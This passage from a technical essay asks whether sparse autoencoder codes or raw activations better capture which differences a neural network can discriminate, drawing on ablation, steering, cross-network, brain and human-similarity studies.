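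Cacioli's results are a reason to repeat the test at several layers. In both main models, distances between activations for numbers, durations and lengths fitted a logarithmic scale at all 16 later layers tested. Yet both models performed at chance when comparing two durations or two lengths. The questions mixed units such as minutes and hours, and Cacioli did not run the planned single-unit version, so the models may have failed only at converting units.

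The results for numbers don't have this problem. Moving Llama's activations along a magnitude direction at layer 5 changed its answers about four times as much as moving them in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. Mistral's ratios were closer together, at 2.9 and 2.3. These interventions tested only one direction per layer, so the late layers may use magnitude in some other way. Cacioli studied only raw activations, and no published study seems to have compared raw and sparse distances in a test like this.

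### What the code leaves out

An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain any information about the input that the activation lacks. It can still win the test, because rearranging the same information can give distances that predict discrimination better. But it can also lose information that the network uses. If e is the reconstruction error, the difference between two activations is

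y − y′ = (ŷ − ŷ′) + (e − e′)

Later layers receive both parts, while the code determines only the first.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90 per cent of its length. This is partly reassuring for neighbouring shades with activations y and y′. If the predictable part of the error is By for some matrix B, it differs between the two shades by B(y − y′), which shrinks as the shades get closer. The rest of the error might not shrink, and it also accounted for a proportional share of the performance lost when reconstructions replaced the activations. A larger dictionary may not solve the problem, because larger SAEs had high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones.

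Researchers usually measure lost performance by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and running the rest of the network. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a score of 98.2 per cent for an SAE with 16 million latents, on a scale where 100 is the original network's performance and 0 is its performance when zeros replace the activations. According to the paper, zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score highly. If zeros raised the network's prediction loss by 7 units, for example, a score of 98.2 per cent would mean that the reconstructions still raised it by about 0.13.

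Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, analysed an ordinary SAE that raised the loss of GPT-2 Small by 0.145, from 3.14. An increase of that size matters because it means the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 13 per cent on average (geometric mean).

Such averages may hide the loss of particular colours, so the researcher should repeat the discrimination test with reconstructions in place of the activations. If the network can no longer tell two greens apart, the SAE has lost a difference that the network uses. She can check this by adding the second green's reconstruction error to the first green's reconstruction, so that later layers receive ŷ + e′. If the network then responds as it does to the second green, the difference was in the error.

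### Training the dictionary on its effects

The usual reconstruction loss penalises errors of the same size equally, even if an error in one direction changes the network's output and an error in another does not. Braun and colleagues therefore trained SAEs end to end. They inserted the SAE's output into the network, ran the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimised the KL divergence between the original and new output probabilities, plus the usual sparsity penalty. When each SAE increased the network's loss by about 0.145, the end-to-end SAE used an average of 27.5 active latents, compared with 69.4 for the ordinary one.

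However, the network can produce similar outputs from different intermediate activations. With the end-to-end SAE in place, activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, and end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds learned quite different latents. Braun and colleagues trained a second version that also had to keep the activations in all later layers close to the originals. It averaged 36.8 active latents, and its results in later layers and across seeds were much closer to those of ordinary SAEs.

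The second version suits a quality space better, since its latents have to produce both the right output and roughly the right intermediate steps. It also left out at least one direction that the ordinary SAE represented faithfully but that hardly affected the output. But the training averages over ordinary text, so if the difference between two shades rarely affects the next word, training does little to make the SAE keep it, even if the network can tell the shades apart when asked. The sparsity penalty still pushes codes apart, and nothing in the training makes distances between codes match discriminability.

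End-to-end training took Braun and colleagues 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) got similar benefits by training an SAE in the usual way and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20 to 50 per cent of the extra prediction loss. A correction that changed the SAE in only two directions achieved more than half of the benefit, so much of the damage seems to come from an error that is easy to fix. The effects on other tests were mixed. ReLU SAEs, for instance, got better at representing concepts with single latents but worse at removing misleading correlations from a classifier.

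*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adjusts the network to fit the SAE instead. This wouldn't suit the discrimination test, because the researcher would be measuring an altered network.

### Inputs that interference makes alike

In the pentagon example's raw activation space, an input with only feature 1 is 1.18 from an input with only feature 2, and 1.90 from one with only feature 3. Suppose that a later layer measures each feature, subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero. Each single-feature input then gives 0.69 for its own feature and 0 for the others, so every pair of these inputs is 0.98 apart. If the network discriminates using this layer, it should distinguish all the pairs equally well. The true feature lists predict this, because they are 1.41 apart for every pair, while the raw distances wrongly predict that features 1 and 2 are harder to tell apart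 than features 1 and 3.

The feature lists match the network's discriminations less well when the network can't undo the interference. Features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation as feature 2 at a strength of 0.62, so the network can't discriminate between these two inputs. On a discrimination theory they therefore share one quality, but the true feature lists would assign them different ones.

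An SAE gives identical activations the same code, but it can give nearly identical ones very different codes. Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 1 has latents for hues at 0 and 15 degrees. A hue at 7.4 degrees activates only the first, and one at 7.6 degrees only the second, so their codes are (0.99, 0) and (0, 0.99). The codes are 1.40 apart, although the activations are only 0.003 apart. If the network can't detect a difference of 0.2 degrees, the SAE has created a quality boundary that the network lacks. JumpReLU codes can also jump at their thresholds, while ReLU codes change gradually. The researcher should therefore include pairs of stimuli on either side of such a jump.

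Little direct evidence shows how much interference real networks filter out. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows a related effect in a toy model. Pushing a latent the wrong way had a measured effect of exactly zero because the final ReLU cut off the result. According to the paper, a latent can also have the right decoder direction even if the encoder fails to activate it when the feature is present. The dictionary would then look correct, but the distances between codes would be wrong.

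### Whose space is it?

Even if sparse codes predicted the network's discriminations better than raw activations did, a critic could object that the space is a product of the SAE rather than the network, because the network never computes the code and no later layer uses it. A defender could reply that later layers respond to directions in activation space, and that the SAE may have found those same directions.

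The defender still has to show that later layers use the similarity between the scarlet and crimson directions. Later layers might instead respond to each direction separately, as honeybees do with dances in an example from Paßler and Doerig. The number of wiggles in a bee's dance tracks the distance to nectar, so similar dances indicate similar distances, but bees don't compare dances to work out how far apart two nectar sources are.

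For very small steps, one distance does depend only on the network. If we change an activation by δ, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately

½ δᵀFδ

where the matrix F records how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction at that point. Unlike raw distance, this doesn't depend on how the units are scaled. Applied to two reconstructions, it becomes

½ (c − c′)ᵀ(W_dᵀFW_d)(c − c′)

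The middle matrix is like the decoder's Gram matrix, but it leaves out overlaps that don't affect the output. For example, it keeps a similarity between scarlet and crimson only if that similarity affects the output.

This favours the critic, because we can compute the same number directly from ŷ − ŷ′, without the code. The SAE can help us find important directions, but we don't need it to define the distance. F also changes from point to point, so the formula works only for short steps. Because F comes from the outputs, it isn't an independent candidate in the discrimination test, though it could give the researcher an idea of the best result to expect from the other two distances.

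### Removing and changing latents

The case for SAE features depends on whether the network uses the directions that SAEs find. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that fire on a single token. Deleting them lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But the results differed more between families of SAEs than between sizes within a family, so how important a latent seems depends partly on which SAE the analyst chooses. For one family, the token returned to near its original rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time, which suggests that other parts of the representation made up for the missing latent.

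Small groups of latents sometimes account for much of a direction's effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) began with a direction that a probe had found for classifying statements. Removing that direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of statements. Removing 16 of the SAE's 16,384 latents, chosen because they were aligned with the probe and the output was sensitive to them, changed it on 12.1 per cent. Removing the 16 latents most closely aligned with the probe changed it on 6.8 per cent, and removing random latents changed it on 0.7 per cent.

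*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found no such concentration in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the most active latents did no more damage than removing random ones. The difference may be due to the selection method, since a latent can be highly active without affecting the output much. *From Input to Output* (2026) found that steering worked better when researchers selected latents by their effect on the output as well as by what activated them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that the effect of changing a latent can also vary with the context. A latent that fires on red, for example, may not be the one that makes the network respond to something as red.

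Comparisons with randomised SAEs weaken the evidence further. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the latents whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a set threshold. A trained SAE had 328, but replacing its encoder with a random one raised the count to 3,040, because nearly every latent was then active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with random, frozen decoders explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 81 per cent for trained ones. Yet on a test of editing the model through the SAE's latents, they scored 0.49, close to the trained SAEs' 0.53.

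A successful edit may work through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. In a simple version, an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 for real inputs, but the output depends on it. An analyst finds that the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) separates red from blue, and gives the blue activation red's value along that direction. This adds (1, 1), turning (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes only because the second entry is now 1, which never happens with a real input.

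### Steering and probing without an SAE

SAEs did worse than several simple methods on AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. If SAEs found the directions that a network uses, we might expect them to be particularly good for controlling it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the AxBench result. They brought SAEs close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method of fine-tuning a model with small added matrices. The dictionary therefore contained the useful directions, but they needed labelled data to select and label the latents. They also found that very sparse codes might not be necessary for steering, so success at steering is weak evidence that the network's own code is sparse.

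Lamsiyah and colleagues report a larger gap on CLaS-Bench, which tests control over a model's output language. Steering with the average difference between raw activations for different languages scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same method applied to SAE latents. The two scores come from different layers, so the choice of space may not explain the whole gap.

Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal states, also tend to do better with raw activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data with known features, so researchers can check every answer. It reports F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. Linear probes on raw activations averaged 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) found that, in a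 model trained on neutrino data, a linear probe could predict errors in reconstructing a particle's direction well, while no single latent passed the tests for that property. But the SAE separated two types of detector activity that principal component analysis combined in one direction.

These comparisons depend on the baseline. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues (2025) got good results when they compared SAE classifiers with probes that used only the last token's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes seemed to have an advantage when they pooled information across tokens, but this advantage shrank when the raw probes could pool it too.

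A probe that works well on raw activations is little evidence that the distances between those activations are right, because the probe uses only one direction. It might separate two greens perfectly even though their activations are almost the same distance apart as those of two shades the network can't distinguish.

The causal evidence has a similar gap. It supports the claim that later layers respond to some of the directions that SAEs find, but not that they use the distances between sparse codes. To test the distances, a researcher could start with the activation for scarlet and change its code to the code for another colour, while keeping the reconstruction error:

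y + W_d(c′ − c)

Keeping the error means that any change in the output comes from the change in the code. In the earlier example with one latent per shade, the codes for crimson and blue are both 1.58 from the code for scarlet. If later layers use those distances, changing scarlet to crimson should affect the output as much as changing it to blue. If the change to crimson has a much smaller effect, the raw distances are the better guide, since crimson is only 0.71 from scarlet in the raw space. She should repeat this with many pairs, add random changes of the same lengths, and check that the edited activations resemble ones that real colours produce.

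## Comparing the spaces across networks, brains and human judgements

Researchers have mostly tested the two spaces against something outside the network, such as another network, a human brain or people's judgements of similarity, rather than against the network's own discriminations. If the sparse codes of two networks agree better than their raw activations do, the SAEs have probably found something the networks share, but this doesn't show that either network uses the similarities between those codes.

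### Matching units

Longon and colleagues, whose toy networks stored the same features in different neurons, tested whether SAEs could bring out what such networks have in common. Their main measure is soft matching, which pairs the units of one network with the units of another so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible:

score = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in the first network and unit j in the second over the same inputs, and P gives the weight of each pairing. The weights add up to 1, and every unit within a network has the same total weight. If one network has more units, the weight of a unit in the smaller network can be split among several units in the larger one.

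Superposition lowers this score. Suppose each neuron in one network responds to a single feature, while a neuron in the other responds equally to three. If the features are independent and equally variable, the three-feature neuron's correlation with each of the three corresponding single-feature neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If a neuron in one network combines features 1 and 2 equally and a neuron in the other combines features 2 and 3 equally, their correlation is 0.5.

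The toy networks had 8, 16 or 32 neurons to represent 64 features, each present in 10 per cent of inputs. Longon and colleagues trained two networks of each size from different seeds, then trained a separate TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network. They did the same for pairs of image classifiers, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, at an intermediate and a deep layer. A longer, sparser code might match better regardless of its content, so they also compared a randomly initialised SAE on one network with the trained SAE on the other.

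The table shows whether the codes of two networks agreed more or less than their raw activations did. The last column replaces soft matching with linear regression, which predicts one network's values from weighted sums of the other's.

| Pair of networks | Soft matching | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Toy, 8 neurons | Less | Less |
| Toy, 16 neurons | More | Less |
| Toy, 32 neurons | More | More |
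| ResNet50, intermediate layer | Less | Less |
| ResNet50, deep layer | More | Less |
| ViT-B/16, intermediate layer | More | Less |
| ViT-B/16, deep layer | More | Less |

Longon and colleagues suspect that the two 8-neuron networks shared too few features for SAEs to help. For ResNet50's intermediate layer, they suggest that simpler features may already each have their own neuron, so the SAE mostly adds errors. That explanation fits the larger gain at the transformer's deeper layer, but nobody can check it directly because the true features of these networks are unknown.

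Even a large gain in soft matching may leave the distances between inputs unchanged. Suppose two networks each store two independent features in two neurons. In the first, each feature has its own neuron, and in the second, the same features are rotated by 45 degrees. The distances between inputs are identical in both networks, but the soft-matching score is only 0.71. SAEs that recovered the two features in both networks would raise the score to 1, although neither network had any superposition to undo.

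Soft matching is therefore evidence about axes. Separately trained networks share latents more than they share neurons, which matters if a quality space has dimensions as well as distances but is nearly irrelevant if only distances count.

### Predicting one network from another

Rotating a network's units doesn't affect linear regression, because regression can use any weighted sum of them. It can still fail under superposition. In the earlier example, one network stores red, green and blue as three vectors in a plane that add up to zero. Suppose a unit in a second network gives 1 for red and 0 for green, blue and a blank input. Any linear prediction that gives 0 for the blank must give values for the three colours that add up to 0, so it can't give 1, 0 and 0. A linear prediction from the sparse code, in which red is (1, 0, 0), can match the unit exactly.

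Longon and colleagues found that one network's sparse code generally predicted the other's raw activations better than its raw activations did. Predicting one sparse code from the other usually worked less well than predicting raw activations from raw activations, as the table shows. They attribute this to reconstruction errors in both SAEs and to redundant latents. The same errors affect soft matching, but its scores for raw neurons are so low that an imperfect SAE can still improve them.

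The less favourable result is more relevant to the choice between the two candidate spaces, because a researcher who treats sparse codes as quality spaces would compare one network's code with the other's. The successful regressions compare a code with raw activations and, like the earlier regressions, do not test the distances within the code.

### Predicting the brain

Longon and colleagues used the same method to predict brain activity in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. Four participants saw 10,000 photographs three times each. The researchers predicted the responses of voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures) in the higher-level ventral visual stream, which helps people recognise objects. They divided each score by a noise ceiling, which estimates the best score possible given how much the measurements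 vary.

For one participant, using SAE latents instead of raw activations improved the predictions by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for ViT-B/16. Results for the other three participants, given in an appendix, were similar. The SAEs were trained without brain data, so the improvement can't come from fitting them to the brain.

All four participants were tested with the same SAE activations. Their agreement suggests that the result holds for other people, but not that it would hold if the SAE were retrained, since retraining can change many of its latents. The brain comparison also used only late layers, where the SAEs had done better under soft matching. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might help by constructing something new instead of undoing superposition.

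*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) compares individual latents with individual voxels using cosine similarity, and reports the most similar latent for each voxel across many models and layers. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, had the highest average similarity, and the image-segmentation model SAM had the lowest. With many thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly similar to a voxel partly by chance. To decide whether SAEs help, a researcher would need to run the same search over an equal number of raw or randomly constructed units.

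### DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues, who derived how superposition lowers similarity scores, tested their prediction on CLIP and on DINO, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. For each of 630 pairs of layer outputs, they fitted regressions on 40,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on another 10,000. In most comparisons, one output's sparse code predicted the other output's raw activations better than the first output's raw activations did.

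The 630 comparisons are not independent. Exactly 630 pairs can be formed from 36 outputs, so each output probably appears in 35 comparisons, including some with other layers of the same model. A systematic advantage for a few outputs could then affect a large share of the results.

The way the SAEs were trained is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues trained the two SAEs in each pair jointly, with the loss

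L = Σ ‖yᵢ − Dᵢ TopK(Eⱼyⱼ)‖²

where i and j each stand for either output, E is an encoder and D is a decoder. The sum has four terms. Two of them ask each code to rebuild its own activations, as usual. The other two ask each code to rebuild the activations of the other output. The test then measures how well one output's code predicts the other's activations, which is what these two terms trained it to do. Holding back photographs guards against memorising them, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

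The codes also had twice as many entries as the activations. Because an SAE's entries are nonlinear functions of the activations, the extra entries can improve a regression's predictions. Weighted sums of the activations would not, since regression can already form them. For example, suppose that a unit in one network has the value x, distributed symmetrically around 0, and a unit in the other has the value |x|. The correlation between them is 0, but a code with the two entries max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) predicts |x| perfectly, because the entries add up to |x|. This code is sparse and twice as long as the activation, but the example involves no superposition.

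Liu and colleagues also used SAE reconstructions as the prediction targets. These are sparse mixtures by construction, so the theory ought to apply to them. The codes again did better, which confirms that the method can detect the effect but doesn't show that the effect explains the result for real activations. Training each SAE on its own network only would be a useful control, as would replacing its encoder with a random one, but Liu and colleagues describe no random control for this experiment.

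### Comparing neighbours directly

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained a separate TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on each of 30 representations from text models, image models and models trained on both. They then took 1,000 photographs and captions at a time and, without using regression, measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in two representations.

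Sparse codes usually agreed more than raw activations, especially when one representation came from images and the other from text. The exceptions were mostly between models of the same type. Since neither SAE was trained on the other's activations and the test doesn't reweight the latents, this result is better evidence about similarity than the regressions are.

Bangachev and colleagues also found that a much simpler step, subtracting each model's average activation and rescaling the results to length 1, increased agreement for every pair of models. Their sparse codes excluded latents that fired on more than 10 per cent of items, which probably has a similar effect. The fair comparison is therefore between sparse codes and raw activations with their average subtracted.

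Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common single English words than rare ones, and the shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to noise from having fewer training examples. If the same applies to colours, two networks might agree about common reds and disagree about rare shades of teal only because both had learned the teals badly. A researcher should therefore compare the two spaces on equally familiar colours, or at least report results for common and rare colours separately.

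Ten neighbours out of 1,000 is still much coarser than a JND, as it was for Gröger and colleagues.

### Human similarity from odd-one-out choices

The largest resource for human judgements is THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 everyday objects. Participants see three of the objects and choose the one least like the others. The third object provides a context for judging the other two, and participants never have to rate similarity numerically.

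In 2020 Martin Hebart and colleagues used such choices to derive a set of dimensions underlying people's judgements. The method, called SPoSE, gives each object a list x of values that can't be negative. As *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) sets it out, the probability that people choose object k as the odd one out is

P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

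The inner product xᵢ·xⱼ measures how similar i and j are, so k is the likely choice when i and j are the most similar pair. A penalty on the sum of the values keeps the lists sparse, much as the older penalty does for SAEs.

Suppose the dimensions are food, redness and vehicles, and a tomato is (2, 1, 0), a banana (2, 0, 0) and a fire engine (0, 1, 2). The inner product is 4 for the tomato and banana, 1 for the tomato and fire engine, and 0 for the banana and fire engine. The model predicts that people will choose the fire engine as the odd one out 94 per cent of the time, and that they will mostly choose the banana otherwise, because the tomato and fire engine are both red.

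These dimensions look like human counterparts to SAE latents, but a match between the two may not be evidence that both are correct. The predicted choices depend only on inner products, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the choices alone can't show that food and redness are the right axes. The requirements that values be sparse and non-negative do much to determine the axes, and the researchers chose them partly because they make dimensions easier to interpret. An SAE has similar requirements, so some resemblance between its latents and the human dimensions may come from the methods.

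Assumptions of this kind have misled researchers before. Paßler and Doerig give the example of Hans Henning, who built a space of odours in 1916. He and two collaborators had identified six primary odours on a walk through a botanical garden, and he arranged them as the corners of a prism. Starting with these six biased his analysis of the transitions between them, and researchers still disagree about how many dimensions odour has.

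### The dimensions of a vision network

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the same method to human judgements and to VGG-16, an image classifier. The human data were 4.7 million odd-one-out choices. For the network, they used 24,102 images of the same objects and computed inner products between the raw activations in its second-to-last layer. In each set of three images, they treated the two with the largest inner product as the similar pair and the third as the odd one out.

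A newer version of SPoSE found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The similarities derived from the human dimensions correlated at 0.55 with those derived from the network's. Raters classed most of the human dimensions as semantic, meaning they concerned what an object is or what it is for. More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as roundness, or mixed visual and semantic properties.

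Even dimensions that seemed to correspond differed in detail. Correlations between the best matches reached 0.80, but the network's counterpart to the human animal dimension was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh. People and the network also often made the same choice because of different dimensions. Matching choices therefore don't show that two systems have the same dimensions, even when both sets are easy to label.

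Mahner and colleagues computed the network's choices from its raw activations, so their dimensions describe the raw space and can't test whether that space is better than a sparse code. We also can't tell from a correlation of 0.55 how much superposition distorted the raw similarities. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues had earlier found, in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), that agreement with human choices depended on a network's training data and objective, and hardly at all on its size or architecture. A network may differ from people because it learned different things, in which case changing the basis won't make it match.

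They also found that linear transformations learned from one set of human judgements substantially improved agreement with others. Such a transformation is useful for making a network more human-like, but it changes the distances that a comparison of the two spaces is meant to test.

### Sparse dimensions that keep the similarities

Unlike SAEs, the methods for human judgements learn to reproduce similarities directly. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, extended this approach to any table of non-negative similarities, including those between a network's activations. Their method, SRF, looks for non-negative lists X with

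S ≈ XXᵀ

where S is the table of similarities and each row of X describes one input.

Scarlet and crimson had a raw cosine of 0.8 in the earlier example. SRF could represent them as (0.89, 0.45, 0) and (0.89, 0, 0.45), with a shared dimension for red and a separate dimension for what is distinctive about each shade. Their inner product is 0.8, as required. The older SAE penalty favours two unrelated latents, which would give an inner product of 0 and fit badly. So dimensions can be sparse and readable without making similar shades unrelated.

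SRF also sets the number of dimensions by hiding some of the similarities and finding how many dimensions predict them best. This number ranged from 2 to 268 on real data, which included human judgements, brain recordings and CLIP activations. The fitted dimensions accounted for a median of 88 per cent of the variance in the more complete tables. They were fairly stable across 30 random starts, with an average reliability above 0.82 for every dataset.

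SRF has two limitations as a source of quality spaces. First, it reproduces the similarities it receives, so if it starts from raw activations, it will count similarity caused by interference as real. Second, the similarities may not determine the axes. The lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) also have length 1 and an inner product of 0.8, but with these lists scarlet is pure and crimson is a mixture. Adding more colours would rule out some alternatives, though not necessarily all.

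SRF may be most immediately useful for finding small effects. Colour, for example, probably contributes little to the similarity between a tomato and a fire engine, and RSA has little power to detect a dimension that explains only a small part of a similarity table. In simulations, SRF detected such dimensions at noise levels where RSA missed them, because it separated them from the other dimensions before testing.

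### Sparse codes against human categories

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared SAE codes and raw activations directly on human data, using words rather than images. Their dataset came from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each member of a category was. For example, a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. In their main test, they gave the words to Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, in the sentence "This is a ...". They measured raw similarity by cosine and sparse similarity by the overlap in active latents.

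Grouping the words by similarity partly recovered the human categories in both spaces, but the sparse codes did no better than the raw activations and usually did slightly worse. Within categories, the overlap between a word's latents and those of the category name, such as "bird", was almost unrelated to typicality. Raw activations had also failed to capture typicality. The sparse similarities matched the raw similarities more closely than human ratings.

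This is mild evidence against the idea that SAEs bring a model's similarities closer to human judgements. However, the comparison changes the measure of similarity as well as the space. A fairer test would use cosine similarity for both spaces, with the overlap as a further check. Typicality is also very different from sensory quality, since people who see exactly the same colours could still disagree about which birds are typical.

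Bolik and colleagues then added adjectives to nouns. People would say that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, only more specific, so its code should keep the latents for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Sufficiently wide SAEs did this in a toy model, but in the language model, many of the noun's latents stopped firing when adjectives came before it. Some loss is inevitable here for TopK SAEs, because if k latents are already active for "shovel", one for "yellow" can only become active by replacing another. A comparison of coloured objects would have the same problem, because adding a colour could change the code for the shape.

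No one seems to have published the equivalent test on THINGS, although the materials exist. A researcher could compute the odd one out in each set of three objects from an image network's raw activations and from its sparse codes, then count how often each agrees with people. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and the upper limit is how well people agree with one another. The researcher would also need to report ties, because when no two of the three objects share a latent, all three similarities are 0 and there is no odd one out. A random SAE and centred raw activations would serve as controls.

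Judgements of colour would be a better target than judgements of everyday objects. People may pair a fire engine with an ambulance because both are emergency vehicles, so the pairing is weak evidence of how similar they look. Odd-one-out choices also involve the large, hard-to-compare differences that Rosenthal distrusts. Thresholds for telling colour patches apart would avoid both problems, and the researcher could measure the network's thresholds in the same way.

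### What agreement is evidence for

Agreement can increase because a code leaves something out. Suppose that one network represents both colour and texture, and another represents only colour. Each sees four patches: smooth red, rough red, smooth blue and rough blue. If each property has its own direction and all directions have length 1, the distances are:

| Patches differ in | First network | Second network |
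|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Texture only | 1.41 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1.41 |

The two tables of distances correlate at 0.5. If an SAE trained on the first network fails to reconstruct texture, the correlation rises to 1. But the first network may still distinguish rough from smooth, in which case its quality space should include that difference.

Bangachev and colleagues found that ViT-MAE, a model that learns by filling in missing parts of images, had unusually low agreement with other models when they compared raw activations. Comparing sparse codes instead removed most of the gap. The SAE may have revealed features that ViT-MAE's raw geometry obscured, or it may have dropped some of what makes ViT-MAE different. Repeating the comparison with the SAE's reconstruction errors, and checking whether the model uses the information in them, would help to distinguish these explanations.

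Shared structure can also come from the inputs, so a randomised copy of the network is a useful control here too. Even structure that training produced may go unused. Paßler and Doerig mention the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The likeness between a network and a brain is rarely that accidental, but it counts only if later processing uses it.

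A poor match with human judgements is also weak evidence against a space. Suppose a network reliably distinguishes two reds that differ by one step in a digital image, and most people can't tell them apart. Human data would place the two reds at the same point. If raw activations separate them and an SAE gives them the same code, the SAE's space will fit the human data better but fit what the network can distinguish worse.
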